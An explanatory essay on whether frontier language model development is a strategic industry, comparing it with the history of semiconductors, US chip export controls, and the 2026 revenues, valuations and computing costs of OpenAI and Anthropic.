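# Frontier language model development as a strategic industry, and the role of governments in it

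## What makes an industry strategic, and what frontier model development is

Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They read and write text, produce code, answer questions in most fields of knowledge and, with access to a computer, carry out long tasks on their own. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build them, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments now buy these models, use them in war, restrict their release and discuss owning the companies that build them.

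A strategic industry is one whose loss or foreign control would seriously weaken a state's security or economy. Governments became involved in semiconductors, or computer chips, decades ago, and few people now dispute that making them is a strategic industry. Whether frontier model development has become strategic in the same way is an open question. The answer affects how much public money the industry should get and how much freedom its companies should keep.

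### What counts as a frontier model, and who builds one

"Frontier" is a relative term. A model can stop being a frontier model when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, and they have chosen different criteria. California's September 2025 law, SB 53, uses computing power. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives the threshold as more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations), counting both the original training run and later adjustments to the model. The model must also be general in its output and adaptable to many tasks.

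President Trump's executive order of June 2026 classifies models by ability instead. According to another law firm's summary, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, federal agencies must develop classified tests of a model's skill in cyber operations and decide the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". An operation count is simple to state but becomes outdated as developers build more capable models with the same computing power. Tests measure the abilities officials fear more directly, but outsiders cannot inspect them if they are classified.

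PBS lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, among the "frontier labs". *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025) found that established Chinese firms such as Alibaba and startups such as DeepSeek were closing in on the American companies.

### How a company builds one

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. These numbers, called weights or parameters, hold what the model has learned, and nobody writes them by hand. Developers have to find the weights and turn the resulting model into a product, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into stages that need quite different inputs.

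Developers of frontier models start by gathering an immense number of text examples from across the internet. They remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and try to balance topics and languages. This process takes a lot of human labour.

During pretraining, a model predicts the next fragment of text across billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. A run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but has not been trained to be useful.

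Further training, which the industry calls post-training, supplies that. Developers train the base model on selected examples of good work, then reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Human raters judge the outputs, or automatic checks do where answers are plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. Bengio and colleagues say this stage uses a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of labour, though machine-made training examples are reducing the labour. They also found that improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from this stage, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from making models bigger.

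Developers alternate between training and testing the model until it meets their specifications. They then build a system around it that includes a chat window, filters for dangerous requests, and software that lets the model browse the web or use other tools. The main input to this work is expert staff.

Deployment is the release of the finished system. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download, alter and run. Chinese labs are the default source of open-weight models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Whether or not the weights are published, someone must supply computing power each time the model answers, and more of it if the model first writes out a long chain of reasoning. Developers keep monitoring and updating the system after release,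 usually without repeating the pretraining.

Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who needed only 1,000 such examples, and a DeepSeek model that reportedly cost about $10,000 to fine-tune this way, excluding pretraining. Distillation cannot by itself move the frontier forward because it needs a teacher, but it helps followers catch up cheaply, even when the teacher's weights are secret.

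### Where model development sits in the AI stack

Model development depends on things that developers mostly do not make themselves. The full set of layers, known in the field as the AI stack, is usually described as having four: chips, the data centres that house and power them, models, and the applications that people use. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) describes it roughly this way. In a talk at Davos in January 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, added energy as a fifth layer. He placed the economic benefit in the application layer, according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. This view suits Nvidia, which sells chips to the layers above it, but it is not obviously wrong.

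Other versions of the stack are longer or shorter. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) starts with raw materials and ends with phones and other devices, and includes gas turbine makers and telecoms suppliers. Chang and colleagues use only three layers (chips, the software frameworks for building models, and models together with applications) and find few players at the bottom and many at the top. President Trump's order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, July 2025) requires each "full-stack" export package to include hardware with cloud services and networking, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications.

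Every version of the layer diagram includes models, placing them above the physical infrastructure and below or beside the finished products. Their prominence depends a good deal on who draws the diagram. Some companies work in more than one layer. Google, for example, rents out data centres to other developers and trains its own frontier models.

### Four tests for a strategic industry

Governments have used the word "strategic" loosely for a long time. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to pin it down with a formula:

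strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Here it means that firms and individual military services, left to themselves, will not look after the asset as well as the nation needs. Nationalisation, in this formula, is the degree to which the gain or loss falls on one country rather than its rivals, and does not refer to public ownership.

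Because the terms multiply, the product is zero if any term is zero. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but almost any state can make or buy them, so on this account they are not strategic. Basic medical research brings large benefits, but no country can keep them to itself, so it is not strategic either.

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways an externality can arise. Barriers to entry can build up over time, as with aircraft engines, where even state-backed Chinese firms trail the leaders. Benefits can spread through a whole economy, as they did with railways. Supply can also be vulnerable to a cut-off. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, and a British blockade then kept them from Germany's explosives makers. They argue that all three apply to chips.

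The formula is good for thinking with and hard to measure. Four plainer tests cover most of the same ground.

| Test | An industry passes if | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Military dependence | Armed forces would perform markedly worse without its products and could not soon replace them | Soldiers use the products |
| Economic weight | It is very large, or many other industries would stall without it | It is growing fast |
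| Scarcity of supply | Few suppliers exist, and newcomers need years to match them | Entry is expensive |
| Sustained state action | Governments spend, legislate or take control over many years | A minister gives a speech |

Military dependence, economic weight and scarcity are properties of the industry, while state action shows that officials believe the industry matters. Officials have overestimated the strategic importance of some products and overlooked that of others. In 1986, as Ding and Dafoe recount, the United States treated the entire machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many of the tools were standard products available from several places, and the limits held back new European suppliers who were reducing America's dependence on Japan. Two years later the clothing company Avtex announced that it was closing. It was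 the only producer of a rayon fibre essential to American missiles and rockets, a risk that military planners had overlooked.

State action still belongs among the tests, though it cannot replace the other three. Decades of budgets and laws are harder to dismiss than a strategy paper, and government policy can itself change how scarce a product is.

### What governments can do

A government can play six roles towards an industry like this one, several of them at once.

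- Funder: it pays for research, plant or exports. Glickman, in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*, notes that until recently the US federal government paid for most research in AI and related fields.
- Customer: it buys access to models. Anthropic became the first frontier developer with permission to deploy on classified US networks in July 2025, according to Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute.
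- Regulator of release and export: it decides when a model may come out and who may use it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes 18 days in June 2026 when two of the most capable American models went dark worldwide because of the US government.
- Owner: it takes shares. Observer's *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security Officer* (2026) counts $30.8 billion in 49 US equity and similar deals across industries since January 2025; the government's 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel came without a board seat.
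- Developer: it builds and runs AI itself, alongside private companies. Sitaraman and Parek call this a public option.
- Protector against theft: it investigates and prosecutes people who steal models or trade secrets. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a former Google engineer was convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets to benefit China.

These roles can conflict. The US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's models less than a year after they reached classified networks, as Fried also describes. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) finds that both the US and Chinese governments are tightening control over frontier models.

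### Why "AI is strategic" is a different claim

Most statements about AI's strategic importance concern the technology as a whole. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) says that advanced AI systems, once commercial software, are now viewed as a strategic national asset. President Trump's export order calls AI a foundational technology for growth and national security. Even if both claims are right, it does not follow that building frontier models is a strategic industry.

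Every country needs wheat, but Ding and Dafoe rate it as important rather than strategic because a buyer who loses one supplier can find another. Frontier language models could turn out the same way, with countries needing them but not depending on any particular developer. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that models are already becoming commodities.

The strategic layer would then be chips rather than models. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia controls roughly 85% of the world market for the chips that train frontier models, and no model developer has close to that share of its own market. China's spending fits this reading. Its leaders call AI strategic, but Chang and colleagues found that the state gives its heaviest support to chips and much less direct help to models.

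Ding and Dafoe likewise treated AI hardware as a separate strategic asset. For AI in general, they thought the most important factor was spillovers, the gains other industries make by adopting the technology. A country can get many of those gains using a model developed elsewhere. But they wrote in 2020, before frontier training was limited to companies that could spend hundreds of millions of dollars, so barriers to entry may now deserve more weight than they gave them.

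Whether frontier model development is strategic may also depend on the country. The Austrian institute oiip argues that superiority in frontier models is central to the contest between the United States and China, while other countries can get good enough AI without building a frontier model. But the AI they rely on also has to be good enough when a model becomes unavailable. When two leading American models were unavailable for 18 days in June, the effect on a hospital or ministry abroad depended on whether it could switch to another model and how much worse that model was.

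## Semiconductors: how one industry became strategic

Semiconductors took about sixty years to pass all four tests. Armed forces depended on chips almost from the start, when the market was worth a few million dollars. The rest of the economy came to depend on them much later. Supply became scarce later still, once a single Dutch company made the most advanced lithography machines and a single Taiwanese company made most of the best chips.

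### Six decades of state action

In 1958 and 1959, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild invented the integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. It was expensive, and few businesses wanted it, but missile and spacecraft designers did because they needed small, light, reliable computers. According to the economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry, American companies sold $4 million worth of integrated circuits in 1962, all to the government.

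Two programmes dominated the early orders for integrated circuits. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chose Fairchild's circuits for the Apollo guidance computer, and by mid-1963 their prototypes were using about 60% of American output. The air force put Texas Instruments' circuits into Minuteman II, a nuclear missile, which accounted for about a fifth of all sales in 1965. The government bought 72% of the $79 million of circuits sold that year, or roughly $57 million. That was little by Pentagon standards, but it gave manufacturers the volume they needed to improve. The average price of a circuit fell from $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968, when sales reached $312 million and the government's share was down to 37%.

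By the late 1970s, Glickman writes, civilians were buying vastly more chips than the military, and companies had less reason to serve defence. The Pentagon's need for chips had not shrunk, because its 1970s Offset Strategy relied on better sensors and guided weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger army. Its research agency, DARPA, looked for ways to make chips economically without huge production runs. According to former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar, those efforts failed and the agency had to rely on civilian firms.

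Competition from Japan became a security problem as well as a commercial one. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips by the mid-1980s, and Intel left the main memory business in 1985. Worldwide chip sales were about $26 billion in 1986. In September of that year, the American and Japanese governments signed an agreement in which Japan undertook to stop its companies selling chips below cost. A side letter recorded the American expectation that foreign firms would have 20% of Japan's market within five years. The agreement required little government spending, but it raised memory prices for chip buyers. In April 1987 President Reagan accused Japan of breaking the agreement and put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods.

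In 1987, when world semiconductor sales were about $33 billion, fourteen American companies formed SEMATECH, a consortium for research on manufacturing methods. The Defense Department gave it around $100 million a year, for a total of some $870 million by 1996. American firms regained the largest share of the world market in 1993. It is hard to say how much SEMATECH contributed to this, because Intel had also moved into processors and South Korean companies were taking memory sales from Japanese ones.

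Taiwan's government made a smaller investment in the same year. It put up roughly $100 million, about 48% of the starting capital of TSMC, and the Dutch company Philips took 27.5%. The founder, Morris Chang, had spent most of his career at Texas Instruments. TSMC would make only chips designed by other companies, so chip designers no longer needed their own factories. Judged by later influence over the industry, this may be the best investment any government has made in it.

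China began large-scale funding later and spent much more. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) in 2014, when world chip sales were $336 billion. A second round in 2019 raised 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024 raised 344 billion.

American politicians had meanwhile lost interest in the industry. Glickman writes that Obama-era Washington took the country's lead in microelectronics for granted until events in 2016 alarmed defence officials and shortages during the Covid pandemic spread the concern more widely. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories, and a 25% tax credit for investment in chip plants. World chip sales that year were about $574 billion.

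The Act's effect is hard to separate from that of later events. In December 2026 President Trump predicted that the United States would have almost half of world chip manufacturing by the end of his term, and linked this to his tariffs. Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026) also attributes the factory construction to AI investment and CHIPS Act money. The government put some of that money to a different use when it converted unpaid grants into part of its stake in Intel.

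### The industry's size now

Chip sales rose 26% in 2025 to $795.6 billion, according to *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796B* by WSTS, the industry's statistics body. Chen (2026), in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, reports sales of $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in the whole of 2020. In August, WSTS forecast sales of $1.655 trillion for 2026, about double the 2025 total, and about $2.1 trillion for 2027, in *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026).

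Most of this growth comes from memory chips. In its slightly lower June forecast, WSTS (2026) expected memory sales to rise from $230 billion to $804 billion in a year, 80% of the whole industry's increase. Gluts have often followed memory shortages, so the 2026 total is a less reliable measure of the industry's economic importance than the 2025 total. AI demand is behind much of the boom, so the chip sales used as a benchmark for the AI industry are growing partly because of AI.

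### The chokepoints

An advanced chip passes through many companies, and at a few steps there is almost nobody else to turn to.

The first of these is design. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, far too many for people to place by hand. Engineers describe what the chip should do, and software works out the layout, checks it for errors and simulates the result. Most of this software comes from Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the United States. Their programs have to match the manufacturing process of the factory that will make the chip, so the three companies work closely with chipmakers for years. In May 2025 the US government told them to stop supplying China without a licence. It lifted the restriction about six weeks later as part of a trade deal.

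The second is lithography, which prints the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer with light. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. A laser produces EUV light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Very smooth mirrors then direct the light, because lenses would absorb it. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, each for well over $100 million. The Dutch government has not allowed it to sell them to China.

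The third is production. TSMC makes around nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors, including Nvidia's, mostly in Taiwan. Competing with it takes more than buying the machines, because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps over several months, and a small error in any of them can ruin the chips. Commercial success depends on yield, the share of chips that work, which factories raise by running production, finding faults and adjusting the process.

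High-bandwidth memory has become another chokepoint. It consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, found that the Chinese company Huawei relied entirely on memory imported from South Korea for its AI chips. The US government restricted those sales in December 2024, but newspapers had reported the plan six months earlier, so Huawei had time to stockpile.

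Copying any of this takes many years, mainly because so little of the knowledge is in blueprints. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers began using the technology for volume production only around 2019. It took that long even with help from ASML's largest customers and from specialist suppliers such as Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors. A country cut off from the machines would have to reproduce those suppliers as well. The leaders also keep improving, so a newcomer that takes ten years to reach today's standard will still be ten years behind.

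Chinese factories can still get near the frontier by printing each layer in several passes with older machines, as TSMC and Samsung both did before they changed to EUV. This method costs more and ruins more chips. Rhodium Group cites press reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, raised the yield on Huawei's AI chips from 20% to 40% in about a year. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers helped, because their governments let them keep servicing machines already in China. The companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers would soon replace them and they would no longer be able to see what the factories were doing.

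### US export controls since 2022

The current American controls began on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, as JD Supra describes. American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines at once. The rules also apply to many foreign companies, because the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software.

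Nvidia responded by designing a slower chip for China, the H800, that stayed within the limits. The bureau banned that too in October 2023, citing Chinese military modernisation in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Nvidia then made a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the bureau imposed the memory restrictions and added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*).

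The Biden administration's last and most ambitious step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted all countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none, and everyone else faced caps and conditions. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

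The new administration treated chip exports partly as something to bargain with. In August 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold in China in return for export licences. In September, the bureau extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it. It then suspended the change for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025) as part of a truce in the trade dispute with China.

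In December 2025 President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that each chip goes from TSMC's factories to the United States for inspection, where the government collects the 25% as an import duty before the chip is sent to China. The chips may take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. Officials apparently hoped that controlled sales would slow China's efforts to replace Nvidia.

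The formal rule followed in January 2026. The bureau had refused almost all such applications, and *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that policy with case-by-case review. Exporters must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Exporters may sell China no more than half as many units of a given chip as are shipped to customers in the United States.

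Under these terms, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the bureau approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. A senior Nvidia lawyer told the committee that Chinese firms had commented on the draft conditions through Nvidia, though it is unclear whether officials accepted any of their changes.

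Actual sales were lower. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. If the 25% applied to the full price of every chip, the government's share would be about $600 million. Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped these shipments, and gave no reason.

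By late 2026 the politics of chip exports had reversed. Jensen Huang briefly lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 1 December Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, but said the company had never knowingly sold to anyone it expected to divert them, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

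Chinese companies could also use banned chips by renting time on them in other countries. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it operates. Chinese companies could still rent from data centres owned by others, but a rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives in the bureau's own unit of performance, is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Frontier training runs use far more than that, so the rule covers any serious attempt at one. Tencent's president said that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

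The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only certain approved companies are exempt. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

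Congress is now close to taking some of these decisions away from the president. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not passed as of 4 December:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
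- The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking tools, including those from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. After negotiations with allies, the United States would impose the limits on foreign companies itself. Toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines, which would narrow the gap that helped SMIC.

The main argument against the export controls is that excluding Nvidia gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve. The worry is reasonable, and China has responded to the controls by increasing support for its own chipmakers. But China was funding a domestic industry eight years before the controls began, so selling it more Nvidia chips would probably not end that policy. Smuggling is a more immediate weakness. The Indian Express reports that a recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest they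 were trained on banned Blackwell chips. The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers but have not cut it off.

### The four tests at three dates

| Test | Early 1960s | 1986 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military dependence | Yes, for new missiles and spacecraft | Yes, across advanced weapons | Yes, across nearly all equipment |
| Economic weight | No: $4 million in sales in 1962 | Partly: $26 billion, and essential to computing | Yes: $574 billion, and essential to most industries |
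| Scarcity of supply | Briefly: few makers, but others soon entered | Partly: Japan led in memory, but newcomers could still enter | Yes: one maker of EUV machines, one dominant advanced chipmaker |
| Sustained state action | Beginning, through purchases | Yes, through trade policy and then research funding | Yes, through subsidies and export controls in several countries |

Semiconductors first became strategic because the military depended on them, and that dependence lasted after the military had become a minor customer. In 1962, the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies sold, for use in missiles and spacecraft. By 1986, the Pentagon needed chips for far more weapons but had little influence over the companies making them, so it started paying for research that would help their civilian business.

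It is harder to say when chips became important to the economy. Chip sales were equal to less than 0.2% of world output in 1986 and nearly 0.6% in 2022. Both figures are small, but the effects of a shortage are better evidence of how much the economy depends on chips. A shortage in 1962 would have delayed a missile and a moon landing, whereas in 2021 carmakers around the world had to stop production lines and built millions fewer vehicles than they had planned. The chips they lacked often cost only a few dollars.

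## How large frontier model development is in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest companies whose main business is frontier models, will have combined revenue of about $90 billion in 2026. World chip sales will be about $1.8 trillion, twenty times as much. The two developers' revenue is less than 0.1% of world output, roughly half the share that chip sales had in 1986.

The sector looks much bigger by other measures. Investors value the two companies at more than $3 trillion, which reflects a guess at future profits rather than current revenue. Training costs show how much a company must spend to compete. Four technology companies plan capital expenditure of over $700 billion this year, largely on data centres, but that includes facilities for all kinds of AI and for other uses.

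### Revenue and losses

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). It was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, cited in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Most of the growth comes from businesses that use its Claude models to write software and do office work. About 250 of them spent at least $10 million each in the past year.

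OpenAI has far more users but now less revenue. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The 2024 and 2025 figures for OpenAI below are from Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business.

| Period | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result |
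|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.4 billion | −$3.0 billion | $3.7 billion | −$8.8 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | −$8.1 billion | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | about $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion |

OpenAI's 2026 losses are larger than the figures here show, because the company excludes what it pays staff in shares. That pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. With it included, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. The company had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to cover about three years of losses at the current rate.

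Anthropic's headline loss, by contrast, overstates how much its operations lost. It reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules record that rise as a loss. Anthropic's operating loss over the same nine months was about $1.3 billion, or 4% of revenue.

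Some of Anthropic's revenue may not last. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably include rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation that helps followers catch up.

### Why annualised revenue misleads

Companies and newspapers most often quote annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion on 31 October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months before, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

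For a company growing this fast, annualised revenue is much higher than sales over the past year. At the end of September Anthropic's annualised revenue was $71 billion, but its revenue over the previous twelve months was about $35 billion, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The annualised figure projects recent sales over a full year, and OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn shows that growth can stop.

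OpenAI and Anthropic also calculate annualized revenue differently. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Outside investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI estimated $70 billion for September, while OpenAI's own figure was about $50 billion. The $20 billion difference is larger than the two companies' combined revenue for 2025. Shares in Nvidia and other AI-related companies fell when OpenAI's figure came out, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026).

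### Valuations

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It and some of its shareholders sold $81 billion of shares, the largest initial public offering on record. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised to staff and others. The company ended its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026), nearly ten times its valuation in September 2025. The shares later fell below the offer price, then rose to 45% above it by early December, valuing the company at about $2.2 trillion.

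OpenAI is still private. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November. It had hoped for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and at least $30 billion of new money, but cut its fundraising target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors became more cautious, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

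Together the two are worth almost as much as Nvidia, the leading chip company, which had a market value of $3.6 trillion on the day Anthropic listed. But at $2.2 trillion, Anthropic is valued at 27 times its annualised revenue and about 60 times its revenue over the past year, so nearly all of its value depends on future growth. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion shortly before the listing. When informed estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, valuation reflects investors' hopes more than the size of an industry.

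### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Neither company publishes the cost of training a single model. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and they also pay for experiments, failed attempts and models they never release.

Anthropic's filing allows a better estimate of the total. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that $2.38 billion of this went on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access to Claude. At least $5.93 billion, or about $33 million a day, therefore went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Some of that money wasn't spent on training, since Claude now writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code.

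OpenAI reports its research spending in a broader category that includes salaries. Spending in that category rose from $7.8 billion in 2024 to $19.2 billion in 2025, more than the company's revenue that year. Of the 2025 total, $10.6 billion went to Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI. Taking the two companies together, $10 billion a year looks like a reasonable minimum for a developer that wants to lead. Followers can spend less, but even DeepSeek, known for training models cheaply, was close to raising $12 billion in October.

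Training costs also favour companies that are already large. A developer pays about the same to train a model whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million do. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use was slightly more than its revenue. A year later that spending was five times higher but came to only 36% of revenue. Serving customers had become very profitable by then, leaving Anthropic about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue before partner fees, marketing and research.

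In the third quarter, Anthropic ran short of computing power and bought $5 billion worth on short-term contracts, which cost more than long ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts its computing and infrastructure costs for the quarter at $10 billion, more than in the previous six months. Anthropic earned about $1.70 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, down from $2.08 in the second quarter.

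### Spending on data centres

Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is $720–740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). In January, the four companies expected to spend around $640 billion. Microsoft has since cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less.

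On its own, this is a poor measure of frontier model development. It includes data centres for ordinary cloud computing, search and advertising, as well as Amazon's warehouses. It also leaves out other companies that build data centres for AI, such as Oracle. And some of the increase reflects much higher prices for memory chips.

Measuring computing power avoids the price problem. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. New capacity is still growing faster than the four companies' spending, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

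Developers rent capacity in most of these data centres on long contracts rather than paying for them up front, and the contracts help the owners justify building them. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Anthropic had about $895 billion of commitments at the end of September. About $447.5 billion of that falls before the end of 2030 and $69.8 billion within a year, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

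The coming year's bill is twice Anthropic's revenue for the past year but less than its annualised revenue, and the company raised more than $100 billion in November. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon at least $224.5 billion over the next decade whether or not it uses the capacity. But from early 2027 it can leave a contract worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's rival AI business, at 90 days' notice.

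### Setting the sector beside chips

OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion of combined annualised revenue by July 2026, according to the AI writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The latest figures add up to $131 billion ($81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI), which is about 16% of the world's 2025 chip sales of $795.6 billion.

That comparison uses the developers' latest pace but the chip industry's sales from the previous year, and chip sales have also been growing quickly. On 1 December, WSTS raised its forecast for 2026 chip sales to $1.803 trillion, according to Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs* (2026). Against that forecast, the developers' share falls to 7%.

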